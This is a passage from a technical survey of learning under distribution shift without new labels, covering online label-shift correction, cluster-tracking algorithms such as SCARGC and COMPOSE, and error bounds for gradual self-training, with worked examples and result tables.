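Another version, generalised label shift, requires only that each class look the same in the features that a model extracts from the inputs. For example, X-rays from a new scanner might be brighter but still give the same features. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) covers this case for data that arrive continuously and updates the features during use. Both versions allow more kinds of drift but still require something about the classes to stay fixed.

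### Proportions that keep changing

The prevalence of influenza changes with the season, so a single correction soon goes out of date. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, studied a stream in which inputs arrive one at a time, the class proportions can change at every step, and no labels arrive.

The confusion-matrix formula can be applied to each input separately. In the hospital example, a flagged patient gives a prevalence estimate of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 114%, and an unflagged one gives (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −29%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but if 41% of patients are flagged, the estimates average 30%. The individual estimates are noisy but unbiased, meaning they are right on average.

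The same trick estimates how well any candidate classifier would perform. Its error rate is

π · (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − π) · (false positive rate)

and both rates can be measured on the old labelled data. The original classifier has an error of 15% at 50% prevalence. A stricter one with rates of 0.8 and 0.1 also has 15%. At 30% prevalence, the original has an error of 17% and the stricter one 13%, so the hospital should switch. The engineer in the last section had no way to check whether an update helped. Under label shift, such a comparison needs no new labels.

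With an unbiased estimate of the loss, algorithms from online learning, the study of decisions made one step at a time, can choose the correction. Wu and colleagues tried three approaches. The first averages all past estimates of the class proportions, the second averages only those from a recent window, and the third, online gradient descent, adjusts the correction slightly after each input in the direction that reduces the estimated loss.

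Their only test on naturally occurring drift used computer-science papers submitted between 1991 and 2020. The classifier assigned each abstract to one of 23 subject categories, whose popularity changed over the years. They trained it on the earliest half of the papers and tested it on the latest quarter, about 58,000 papers.

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.21 |
| Average of all past estimates | 25.62 |
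| Window of 10,000 papers | 25.87 |
| Window of 1,000 papers | 26.09 |
| Window of 100 papers | 30.14 |
| Online gradient descent | 25.52 |
| Best fixed correction, chosen with the true labels | 25.56 |

The gain was less than two percentage points. The vocabulary within each field probably changed over the same years, and reweighting the classes can't correct for that. The shortest window did worse than no adaptation, presumably because 100 papers are too few to estimate 23 proportions. In simulations with photographs, a window could also fail because its timing didn't match the drift. When the proportions switched every 100 steps, a 100-step window had an error of 12.15%, compared with 11.63% without adaptation.

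### What a regret bound promises

Such algorithms often come with a bound on regret, which is an algorithm's extra loss compared with a competitor chosen in hindsight. Wu and colleagues use the best single correction for the whole stream as the competitor. Under certain assumptions, the average extra error of gradient descent after T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T, so the limit is ten times smaller for a stream 100 times as long.

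This guarantee can be weak. If the prevalence alternates between 10% and 90%, the best single correction may be none, so an algorithm that never adapts could satisfy the bound.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with the best model at every step. They also object that the proof for gradient descent needs a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), because Wu and colleagues supported convexity with experiments but did not prove it. Bai and colleagues use a different loss estimate, which can also be non-convex because estimated class proportions can be negative, but its average is convex, which is enough for their proof.

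Their bound depends on V_T, the total change in the class proportions over the stream's T steps. A fall in prevalence from 50% to 30% adds 0.4 to V_T, since the sick share falls by 0.2 and the healthy share rises by 0.2. Up to constants, total dynamic regret is at most V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or (V_T/T)^(1/3) per step. Spreading the same total change over eight times as many steps halves the per-step bound. If the proportions jump by a fixed amount at every step, V_T grows in proportion to T and the per-step bound stays constant.

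The best step size depends on V_T, which nobody knows in advance, so the ATLAS algorithm runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with a lower estimated loss. A stream of 10,000 steps needs only nine learners. In a simulation with abrupt random changes, ATLAS had an average error of 4.04%, compared with 6.40% for the earlier gradient method and 7.79% without adaptation. When the proportions changed slowly and steadily, averaging all past estimates gave a lower error than ATLAS (4.70% against 5.44%).

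Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, avoid the convexity problem by separating the estimation of class proportions from the correction of the classifier. They track the changing proportions by averaging the noisy estimates over periods when little seems to have changed. They then use the Bayes formula to correct the original classifier, which can be of any type, including a decision tree. Their bound grows with T and V_T at the same rate as that of Bai and colleagues, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

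A method with the best possible rate can still have a much higher error than a classifier corrected with the true class proportions. On a standard set of small photographs with random changes in proportions, the static model had an error of 16%, ATLAS 13% and the method of Baby and colleagues 10%. With the true proportions, the same classifier had an error of 5.4%. All of these bounds assume that P(X|Y) is fixed, so they don't apply to the hospital whose patients' symptoms have changed.

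### Estimating proportions with no labelled data at all

The methods so far have all relied on old labelled data, at least to train the classifier. In *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) start without any for their task, class-incremental learning, where new classes arrive in batches and the model has to recognise them as well as all the earlier ones. In their version, each batch contains only unlabelled images and the names of the new classes. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, makes the first predictions by comparing each image with the class names.

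If CLIP assigns few images to a class, the class may really be rare, in which case the predicted proportions should be kept, or CLIP may respond poorly to the class's name, in which case they should be corrected. To decide which, Tang and colleagues adjust a copy of the predictions so that all classes are equally common, then group similar images starting from that copy. If the grouping moves the proportions more than halfway back to CLIP's original ones, they treat the imbalance as real and keep the original predictions.

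Always keeping CLIP's proportions lowered average test accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on a set of aircraft photographs with balanced classes, and always equalising them lowered it by 4.1 points on a set of scenes where some classes were more common.

EM then refines the predictions for individual images. Each class has a centre in the space of image features. The algorithm raises an image's probability for the classes whose centres are close to its features, recomputes the centres from the new probabilities, and repeats. Unlike the EM of Saerens and colleagues, it doesn't re-estimate the class proportions, which the previous step set.

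The result is a soft pseudo-label, which gives a probability for every class. An image might get 60% for one type of aircraft and 40% for another. A hard pseudo-label would keep only the first, and if that were wrong, the true class would get no weight in training. The classifier used here is linear in its training targets, so training it on the correct probabilities gives exactly the average of the classifiers trained on each possible set of true labels, weighted by probability.

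For each aircraft training image, Tang and colleagues compared the most probable class in the pseudo-label with the true class. The 100 aircraft types arrived either in ten batches of 10 or as one batch of 50 followed by five batches of 10.

| Correct pseudo-labels (%) | Ten batches of 10 | One of 50, then five of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's first predictions | 53.85 | 39.36 |
| N2L, three rounds of self-training on hard labels | 59.27 | 42.61 |
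| New method | 69.00 | 50.92 |

Most of the improvement from N2L, an earlier method, came in the first round of self-training. On the aircraft and a set of bird photographs, the second and third rounds together added at most 0.6 points. On the scenes, where CLIP's predictions were already 93% and 87% correct in the two arrangements, three rounds of self-training lowered their accuracy by about one point.

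The table doesn't isolate the benefit of soft labels, because the two methods differ in other ways. A separate test compared soft with hard labels without the EM step. Soft labels gave a higher average test accuracy in all eight settings, but by two points at most, and on the bird data hard labels were slightly ahead after the final batch. Leaving out EM lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points, so EM seems to matter at least as much as soft labels.

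True labels would still have helped far more. On the aircraft test images, the new method averaged 51% accuracy in the first arrangement and 37% in the second. With true labels in place of the soft ones, it reached 71% and 65%. The method discards its images after each batch and never revises their soft labels, so a mistake in the first batch continues to affect the classifier in every later one.

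## Typing rhythms and weather: following clusters as they move

The corrections for label shift work only while each class keeps the same appearance, and many classes change. For example, the pause between releasing one key and pressing the next can help identify who is typing, but a person's rhythm may change with practice. If each person's rhythm changes slowly and stays distinct from everyone else's, their measurements form a cluster that moves in small steps. An algorithm can then follow the cluster and keep the same label for it.

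Souza, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Data Stream Classification Guided by Clustering on Nonstationary Environments*, built a simple algorithm on this idea, called SCARGC (Stream Classification Algorithm Guided by Clustering). It is meant for extreme verification latency, where labels are available only at the start. They had sensors and robots in mind, for which new labels are expensive once the system is in use.

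### How SCARGC works

In the standard set-up, SCARGC starts with 50 labelled examples and then runs in a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples, group them into k clusters, and give each cluster a class label.
2. Classify each new input as it arrives and store it in a pool.
3. When the pool holds 300 inputs, group them with k-means, starting from the old cluster centres. K-means assigns every input to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the centres settle.
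4. Give each new centre the label of the nearest old centre, and give each input the label of its cluster.
5. If these labels disagree with the classifier's predictions, retrain the classifier on the pool with the cluster labels.
6. Empty the pool and go back to step 2.

The pseudo-labels come from the clusters instead of the classifier, which is the main difference from basic self-training. In stream B, a model retrained on its own predictions kept its old boundary. With cluster-based labels, an input that has crossed the old boundary can still get the right label because it moved with the rest of its cluster.

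Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with class A centred at 2 and class B at 6. In the next pool both classes have moved up by 1, so k-means finds centres at 3 and 7. The nearest old centres are 2 and 6 respectively, so the clusters are correctly labelled A and B. If both classes had instead moved up by 3, and k-means had found centres at 5 and 9, both would be closest to the old centre at 6, and both clusters would be labelled B. Label A could not return in later pools, because each pool's labels come only from the pool before it.

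SCARGC therefore assumes that there is some labelled data at the start, that the drift is incremental, and that the number of classes is known and constant. Umer and Polikar (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms*, explain that drift is incremental when the old and new positions of each class overlap substantially from one step to the next. In the example, the rule for matching centres works as long as each step is shorter than 2, half the distance between the centres, but k-means also has to find the right clusters.

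### Two earlier trackers

The first algorithm for this problem was Krempl's Arbitrary Sub-Populations Tracker (APT), from 2011. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations and tries to pair every new input with one old example. APT estimates the pairing and the drift together using expectation-maximisation, the method used to estimate class proportions in the last section. Each input then takes the label of its paired example. APT assumes that the drift is piecewise linear, and that the subpopulations keep their shapes and are all present from the start.

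Dyer, Capo and Polikar (2014) designed COMPOSE to make fewer assumptions about how the data move. The algorithm labels each new batch from a small set of labelled examples, using a semi-supervised method (one that learns from labelled and unlabelled data together). It then draws a tight outline, called an α-shape, around each class and peels off the outer layers until only a core is left. The examples in the core serve as the labelled data for the next batch. They keep the core because they expect the middle of a class to be most likely to overlap with the class's next position, whichever way it moves. Umer and Polikar note that COMPOSE can work even without overlap, as long as the new inputs of a class lie closer to its own core examples than to those of any other class.

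In tests with artificial data, COMPOSE performed nearly as well as the best possible classifier, with labels for only 5% of the first batch. It also followed a class that split in two and merged again. APT failed to track this class because the split created a subpopulation that had not existed at the start.

The time needed to draw the outlines grows exponentially with the number of features. Umer and Polikar needed almost nine hours to run the original COMPOSE on 1,600 typing samples with ten features each. A later version, FAST COMPOSE, skips the outlines and passes every pseudo-labelled example on to the next batch. It took about a second and was slightly more accurate (85.9% against 84.3%). Selecting the core seems to have added little on these data, and without it COMPOSE is close to plain self-training with a clustering step.

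### The first results

Souza and colleagues compared SCARGC with a static model and with a sliding-window model that received every true label. The average across the synthetic datasets is for SCARGC with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar stored example.

| Accuracy (%) | Static model | SCARGC | Sliding window with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
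| 16 synthetic streams (average) | 62.2 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| Typing rhythms of four users | 68.7 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Nebraska weather over 50 years | 66.2 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

On the synthetic streams, SCARGC did as well without new labels as the sliding window did with all of them. On the typing data, it achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that true labels brought, but that dataset is small, with 1,600 samples from four randomly chosen users.

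The weather result is much less encouraging than it looks. The task was to use eight measurements, such as temperature, pressure and wind speed, to decide whether it rained on a given day at an air base in Nebraska. Of the 18,159 days, 12,461 had no rain, so a model that always predicts no rain also scores 68.6%. The static model scored lower than that, and even the window with all true labels beat it by only 3.4 percentage points.

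Umer and Polikar repeated the weather test with SCARGC and three other algorithms, including FAST COMPOSE, and all four put every day in a single class. They called the result inconclusive. It also casts doubt on an earlier claim for COMPOSE. Dyer and colleagues gave COMPOSE labels for just 18 days and found it "quite competitive" with Learn++.NSE, the ensemble method from the first section, which received labels throughout. But they compared accuracies, and an algorithm can reach a respectable accuracy on these data without any skill at predicting rain.

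Rainy and dry days overlap heavily in these measurements, so they don't form separate clusters that a method could follow. Four of the eight features are temperatures (the daily mean, minimum and maximum, and the dew point), so the clearest groups in the data are probably seasons. Even a method that followed those groups perfectly would be little help in telling rainy days from dry ones.

### When clusters meet

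SCARGC can also mislabel separate clusters if their paths cross. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two classes on a line, A moves up and B moves down by 0.5 per pool. Just before they meet, A is centred at 3.75 and B at 4.25. One pool later, A is at 4.25 and B at 3.75. Each centre is now exactly where the other class's centre was, so SCARGC swaps the labels.

From then on it gets nearly everything wrong, and nothing later corrects this. The check in step 5 doesn't help, because the retrained classifier's predictions match the swapped clusters. No other rule for matching these centres by position would be better, because the inputs would have been the same if the two classes had met and turned back, and then the swapped labels would have been correct. This is the same problem as with streams A and B, but it arises in the middle of a stream that had been easy to follow.

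Dyer and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which two classes suddenly swap labels while the inputs stay the same. COMPOSE can't track this change without new labels.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The number of clusters, k, does not have to equal the number of classes, because one class may consist of several groups or have a shape that a single round cluster describes badly. In its original tests, SCARGC reached 81.1% accuracy with two clusters and 95.0% with four on 1CSurr, a two-class stream in which one class travels around the other.

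Umer and Polikar ran SCARGC with the best value of k for each stream, then with one cluster fewer and one more, to measure the effect of a small error in k.

| Stream | Classes | Best k | Accuracy with one fewer (%) | With best k (%) | With one more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4CR | 4 | 4 | 25.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 2CDT | 2 | 2 | – | 87.8 | 52.0 |
| 4CE1CF | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 92.8 | 49.7 |
| Typing rhythms | 4 | 10 | 57.4 | 88.1 | 58.1 |

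An extra cluster does little harm when the classes stay well apart, as in 4CR, but it can severely reduce accuracy when they overlap. Guessing among five classes would give about 20% accuracy, so the 2.2% accuracy suggests that SCARGC was still separating groups of inputs but had mixed up their labels.

SCARGC did best on the typing data with ten clusters, although there were four users. With nine or eleven, it scored about ten points below the static model in the original tests. It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen ten without true labels. The good typing result therefore shows how SCARGC performs when it is well tuned, and a user without labels may get much worse results.

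Souza and colleagues later proposed a variant, MClassification, that replaces k with a maximum cluster radius. They recommended 0.1 as a radius that generally works. In the retest on typing rhythms, that radius gave 76.9%, while 0.01 gave 90.6%, so the variant is also sensitive to its setting.

Pool size matters too, at least on some data, and involves the same trade-off as the length of a sliding window. Umer and Polikar report that SCARGC was robust to this choice in the original tests. In their own test, the algorithms had to sort 5,412 traffic-camera images into busy and empty intersections. SCARGC, FAST COMPOSE and a third method scored about 76% when the images came in 18 or fewer batches, each with at least 300 images. With 20 batches, all three did worse. Umer and Polikar attribute this to class imbalance, since about half of the smaller batches had a much more uneven mix of busy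 and empty scenes than the data as a whole.

### What the synthetic streams can support

The near-tie on the 16 synthetic streams is good evidence that new labels add almost nothing if clusters move in small steps and stay mostly apart, and k is right. It is weak evidence that real streams meet these conditions, because Souza and colleagues assembled this benchmark for methods that work without new labels, and its designers built the incremental drift into the data. Most of the streams have only two features so that people can watch the clusters move on a screen.

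Some of the streams hardly need adaptation. In later tests a static model scored 0.98 out of 1 on 4CE1CF, the stream on which SCARGC fell to 2.2% accuracy with one cluster too few. The benchmark also does little to separate good methods from bad ones. Umer and Polikar compared seven versions of four kinds of algorithm on 15 datasets, almost all from this collection, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. They asked for data with abrupt changes, recurring states, severe class imbalance, noise and outliers, and expected existing algorithms to fail on some of it.

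The wider field has the same difficulty. Souza and colleagues complain in their 2020 paper on benchmarks that stream-learning methods often rely on specific assumptions about the data, such as purely incremental or purely abrupt change, and that few public real-world datasets exist for testing them. In response, they collected 27 such datasets.

### Predicting the next position

SCARGC looks for each cluster near its last known position. The more recent *AiGAS-dEVL* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2024) also estimates where each cluster is heading. It describes the data with growing neural gas, a network that spreads connected nodes over the inputs and adds more where they are needed. With many nodes, it can trace a long or curved class that k-means would represent badly.

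For each new batch, AiGAS-dEVL first classifies the inputs by their nearest labelled nodes. It then fits new nodes to the batch and labels them in the same way. Next, it pairs old nodes with new ones to minimize the total distance within pairs, and finds the rotation and shift that best map the old nodes onto the new. Finally, it applies the same movement to the new nodes to predict where they will be when the next batch arrives.

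This works well when the movement continues as before. In the stream 4CRE-V1, four classes circle a common centre and repeatedly collide. Performance dropped at each collision but recovered afterwards, probably in part because the method estimates rotation. In 2CDT, both classes move along a diagonal and suddenly reverse halfway. The prediction then pointed the wrong way, and errors rose for a while.

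The tests covered 15 synthetic streams, the typing data and the New South Wales electricity data from the first section, with labels for the first 5% of each. Scores are macro F1, which combines precision with the share of each class that the model finds, averaged over the classes. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the most common class scores badly.

| Macro F1 | Static model | Sliding window of own predictions | AiGAS-dEVL |
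|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 streams | 0.585 | 0.729 | 0.924 |
| 4CRE-V1 | 0.207 | 0.180 | 0.968 |
| Typing rhythms | 0.727 | 0.952 | 0.880 |
| Electricity prices | 0.617 | 0.374 | 0.714 |

The method in the middle column is close to the simplest form of self-training. It clearly beat AiGAS-dEVL on typing rhythms, but on electricity prices it did far worse than the static model, scoring close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

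Arostegi and colleagues acknowledge that AiGAS-dEVL may swap the labels of two classes that stay mixed for several batches, because it labels its nodes using only the previous batch. They warn that the mismatch can then spread through the rest of the stream with no chance of recovery.

A year later, Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues (2025), in *AiGAS-dEVL-RC*, added a memory for recurring drift, which stores the nodes and labels of earlier states. When the outline of a new batch overlaps enough with that of a stored state, the method reuses that state's labels. They tested it by adding a sudden return to an earlier state at the end of nine synthetic streams. The average error was 4.5%, compared with 9.9% without the memory.

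Arostegi and colleagues used nine of the 16 streams in the collection. They left out the other seven because the same arrangement of inputs had carried different labels at different times, so retrieving a stored state could have brought back the wrong labels. This restriction is sensible for testing a memory, but a user without labels can't check whether their own stream meets it.

### Self-labelling when a sensor drifts

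A method can also use small steps without following clusters. *Self-Supervised Learning from Incrementally Drifting Data Streams* (Vaquet, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps a sliding window of recent examples and classifies each new input by a vote among its 51 nearest neighbours. If the vote is confident enough, the method adds the input to the window with its predicted label.

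They give a condition under which neighbouring readings can be trusted to share a class. Suppose a sensor adds an error to the true value, and this error changes by at most L per unit of time. If the window covers a period w, the errors of any two readings in it differ by at most w·L, so two readings within M of each other have true values within M + w·L of each other. For example, suppose the error changes by at most 0.01 a day, the window covers 30 days, and things whose true values differ by less than 0.5 always belong to the same class. Then any two readings in the window that differ by less than 0.2 belong to the same class.

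The argument assumes that only the sensor drifts, so the true values keep their meaning. It concerns the true classes of neighbouring readings and gives no limit on the damage from wrong pseudo-labels once they enter the window. The next section covers bounds on how such errors build up over many small steps.

Vaquet and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of data. The first was light spectra of sugar and coffee, to which they added realistic sensor drift. The second was daily pressure readings from a simulated water network, where the task was to tell whether a pipe was leaking while demand changed with the seasons. The results are given as ranges because they tried three measures of confidence.

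| Labels used for updates | Spectra, accuracy (%) | Water leaks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (static model) | 64.3 | 57.5 |
| All of the model's own predictions | 88.7 | 63.0 |
| Confident predictions, automatic threshold | 88.7–90.8 | 61.4–63.3 |
| Confident predictions, best threshold | 91.7 | 66.8–68.7 |
| Only the correct predictions | 92.0 | 74.3 |
| All true labels | 93.6 | 94.0 |

Self-labelling recovered most of the loss on the spectra, and the simplest version did nearly as well as the more careful ones. It gained little on the leaks. Choosing the best threshold would have helped, but that requires true labels.

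The row for correct predictions describes an ideal filter that removes every wrong pseudo-label. Even with this filter, the leak detector was almost 20 points behind a model given all the true labels. Such a filter keeps mistakes out of the window, but it does so by discarding the inputs the model gets wrong, so the model can't learn from them. Vaquet and colleagues point out that some leaks barely change the pressure at the sensors, and that weekday and weekend patterns add noise.

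### New classes and wrong labels

Recent work also allows the number of classes to change. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) studies drifting streams in which inputs arrive one at a time without labels and a new class can appear at a random moment. COMPOSE could handle a new class in 2014, but only because Dyer and colleagues supplied labels for 5% of that class's examples when it appeared.

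In *ARM-stream*, Cavalcanti, Cerri and Faria (2025) try to make wrong cluster labels repairable, since the link between clusters and classes can change unexpectedly. Existing classifiers based on clustering often guard against this by asking a person for some labels during each normal update, so making them more reliable usually means asking for more labels all the time. ARM-stream is a separate layer around the classifier that is meant to step in only when an update would otherwise fail. The researchers tested it with three existing classifiers that update themselves in different ways (MINAS, CDSC-AL and ECHO), and they describe it as the first error-recovery framework of its kind.

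Cavalcanti and colleagues class this as active learning, so it is not a solution for streams where labels never arrive. But a repair can need very few labels. If two clusters have crossed, swapped labels and separated again, one correct label from either is enough to reveal the swap.

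## School portraits across seven decades: self-training in small steps

Ordinary self-training failed in the two-stream example, but it can follow incremental drift, even without the last section's cluster tracking, if the gap between classes is wide enough. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested this on old school photographs and worked out how fast errors can build up.

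### From 1905 to 1973

The photographs show final-year students at US high schools, and the task is to classify them by gender. Fashion and photography changed over the decades. A small neural network trained on labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935 correctly classified 98% of other portraits from those years, but only 75% of portraits from 1969 to 1973.

Another 14,000 portraits, without labels, cover the years in between. Gradual self-training processes them in date order, with one round for every 2,000 portraits. Each round leaves out the 10% with the least confident predictions.

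This raised accuracy on the 1969–1973 portraits to 84%. Self-training on those portraits directly, without the years in between, gave only 77%.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same comparison on handwritten digits that slowly rotate from upright to 60 degrees, and on artificial data in which two classes form drifting clouds of points in 100 dimensions.

| Accuracy on the final data (%) | Portraits | Rotating digits | Artificial clouds |
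|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 75.3 | 31.9 | 47.7 |
| Self-training on the final data only | 76.9 | 33.0 | 49.6 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 78.9 | 38.0 | 92.5 |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 87.9 | 98.8 |

The method in the third row uses the intermediate data but ignores its order, so most of the gain on the digits came from taking the steps in sequence. On the portraits, following the order added about five points of accuracy, and gradual self-training recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy. Its lead also depended on how long the methods trained. When every method trained for 50% longer, self-training on the final portraits alone reached 80.7%, compared with 83.9% for gradual self-training.

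The method also worked poorly over a longer time span. With 20,000 intermediate portraits instead of 14,000, and a correspondingly later test period, gradual self-training reached 60.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for direct self-training and about 50% for guessing.

### Why small steps help

An example from the paper's proofs shows how the intermediate data can help. Each input has two features, and each class is a single point that moves in two steps.

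| | Class 1 | Class −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| After one step | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| After two steps | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

At the start, either feature separates the classes. Suppose the model uses only the second feature and predicts class 1 when that feature is positive. It classifies every example correctly after one step, but misclassifies every example after two. Self-training on the final data can't fix this, because every pseudo-label is wrong and the new model learns to reproduce them.

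Gradual self-training retrains the model after the first step, while every pseudo-label is still correct. At that point, the second feature separates the classes by much less than the first does. A model that must keep the classes well apart will therefore shift its weight to the first feature, and it will still classify every example correctly after the second step.

### The error after one step

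The theory makes this argument precise for linear classifiers, which compute w·x + b and predict the class from its sign. The length of w may not exceed a fixed limit R, so an input with an output of 1 or more has a margin, or distance from the boundary, of at least 1/R.

The model is trained to minimise the ramp loss. The loss is 1 for any input the model misclassifies. For a correctly classified input, it falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the size of the output rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger outputs. A correct output of size 0.3 therefore has a loss of 0.7.

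Kumar and colleagues measure the size of a step by the Wasserstein-infinity distance. If the old inputs of a class are moved to match the new distribution, with the longest move kept as short as possible, the distance is the length of that longest move. They calculate it for each class and take the larger value, ρ.

They assume that:

- At every step, some classifier within the limit R has a low ramp loss. It need not be the same one each time, so the labelling rule may change along the way.
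- Each step is shorter than the margin, so ρ < 1/R.
- The class proportions stay the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average (their mean squared length is at most B²).

If L is the average ramp loss and the model trains on n unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(new model, new data) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L(old model, old data) + α* + (4BR + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n

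where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier has on the new data.

The factor 2/(1 − ρR) comes from counting wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose ρR = 0.5 and the old model's average loss is 0.01. Moving an input by ρ changes the model's output by at most ρR, or 0.5, so an input that the old model classified correctly with an output above 0.5 keeps its correct label. Every other input had a loss of at least 0.5 before the move. Since the average loss was 0.01, these inputs make up at most 2% of the data, and at most 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

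The wrong pseudo-labels can raise the loss twice. The best classifier for the new data disagrees with them, so its loss on the pseudo-labels may be 2 points higher than its true loss. Self-training finds a model that fits the pseudo-labels at least as well, but this model may have learned the wrong ones, which can add another 2 points to its true loss. The old loss of 1% can therefore add up to 4 points to the new loss.

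The last term shrinks only slowly as n grows. With B = R = 1, δ = 5% and 2,000 inputs per step, it is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

### The error after many steps

Applying the theorem repeatedly gives a bound for T steps. With unlimited data, the final loss is at most β^(T+1) times the initial loss, where β = 2/(1 − ρR). If ρR = 0.5, then β is 4. An initial loss of 1% then gives a bound of 16% after one step and 64% after two. After three steps the bound is 256%, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 100%.

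This formula is slightly loose. If α* is also 1%, applying the one-step theorem directly gives 5%, 21% and 85%, and the bound becomes useless one step later. Smaller steps don't help much, because β is always at least 2. With an initial loss of 2%, the formula passes 100% after five steps, fewer than the seven batches of intermediate data in the portrait experiment. The theory therefore explains why gradual self-training can work but doesn't predict the 84%, even setting aside that the network was not linear and that the class proportions in the portraits changed.

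The bound guarantees that the loss stays at zero for any number of steps if it starts at zero, some allowed classifier separates the classes perfectly at every step, and data is unlimited.

Exponential growth can really happen. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier of a single number, with its boundary at 0 and R = 1. Half of all inputs belong to class −1 and stay at −10. Class 1 sits at 1, except for a few inputs, 1% of the total, that are stranded at −0.49, where the model gets them wrong. The drift then proceeds in pairs of steps:

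1. A small group from class 1, half a percent of all inputs, moves from 1 to 0.5. Its pseudo-labels are still right. Moving the boundary left would classify this group more confidently, but would fit the stranded inputs worse, since their pseudo-label is −1. The stranded inputs outnumber the group, so the boundary stays at 0.
2. The group moves on to −0.49, and the model now gets it wrong too.

More stranded inputs now hold the boundary in place, so the next group can be twice as large, and so on. Over 12 steps, the error rises from 1% to 32.5%, passing through 1.5%, 2.5%, 4.5%, 8.5% and 16.5%. The labelling rule never changed, since a boundary at −5 would have classified every input correctly throughout.

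The paper puts the stranded inputs at −0.1, which doesn't quite work because moving the boundary to −0.5 would lower the ramp loss on the pseudo-labels and also classify those inputs correctly. The argument holds if they are at −0.49 instead. The example shows that the error can grow exponentially, but by about 41% per step, much more slowly than the bound allows.

The growth depends on drift bringing new inputs to the boundary. If the distribution stays the same, Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss after T rounds of self-training is at most T + 1 times the initial loss. An initial loss of 1% could reach at most 11% after ten rounds.

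Stronger assumptions can prevent errors from accumulating. Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the two centres stay well apart and move only a short way at each step, and the first classifier is close to the best one. With unlimited unlabelled data, an idealised form of self-training then finds the best classifier at every step. Each step is too short for the clouds to swap places unnoticed, as the clusters in the last section could. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution near the current model, which Kumar and colleagues don't show for ordinary self-training.

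### Regularisation and hard labels

The limit R is a form of regularisation, a restriction on the model during training. Regularisation is usually used to stop a model from fitting the quirks of a small dataset, so it matters less as the data grow. In gradual self-training, the model changes because of this restriction.

In the two-feature example, the old model outputs only 1/3 for class 1 after the first step. Without a limit on its weights, the model could triple them to output 1. This would reduce its loss on the pseudo-labels to zero without changing any predictions, and the model would misclassify everything after the next step. More data would not help, because the model with tripled weights fits any number of its own pseudo-labels perfectly.

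Soft pseudo-labels cause a similar problem. If a model gives an input a 60% probability of belonging to class 1 and then trains on that probability, its loss is lowest when it predicts 60% again, so its prediction doesn't change. Training on a hard label of class 1 instead pushes the model towards a more confident prediction, as does entropy minimisation, which the next section covers.

To test both points, Kumar and colleagues started from a network trained without regularisation and varied only the self-training. For regularisation, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch.

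| Accuracy on the final data (%) | Portraits | Rotating digits |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation and hard labels | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No regularisation, hard labels | 76.5 | 45.8 |
| Regularisation, soft labels | 80.1 | 44.1 |

The paper's introduction reports slightly larger drops without regularisation, from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on the digits. The 84% and 88% come from the main experiment, where the starting network was also regularised, so the table is the fairer comparison.

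Regularisation improved gradual self-training's accuracy, and most of that improvement remained with more data. In a version of the digit test with 2,000 images, gradual self-training scored 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without. With 20,000 images, the scores were 87.4% and 55.1%.

The objection to soft labels applies only when a model trains on its own probabilities. Tang and colleagues' soft labels came from CLIP, so the classifier could still learn something new from them.

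The choice of loss matters in theory too. The more common hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few inputs far on the wrong side of the boundary can dominate training. Kumar and colleagues construct a case where a model with a small hinge loss gets everything wrong two steps later. But they find that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to minimise.

### Why mixing drift gains nothing

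The portraits and the rotating digits both drift incrementally. Kumar and colleagues also tested mixing drift, using the same starting and final digits. At each of 20 steps, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the final data alone.

The overall mix changes slowly, but each new digit differs from the old ones by about 55 degrees. The Wasserstein-infinity distance is large at every step because it depends on the longest move. The model mislabels most of the rotated digits when they first appear, and there are never any digits at 20 or 30 degrees for it to learn from. A smooth change in summary statistics therefore doesn't guarantee that gradual self-training will work.

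### Bounds that depend on the length of the path

If the exponential bound described typical behaviour, it would be best to take as few steps as possible. Yet experiments had found that a moderately large number of steps helps, as Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out. They proved a bound in which each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it:

final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

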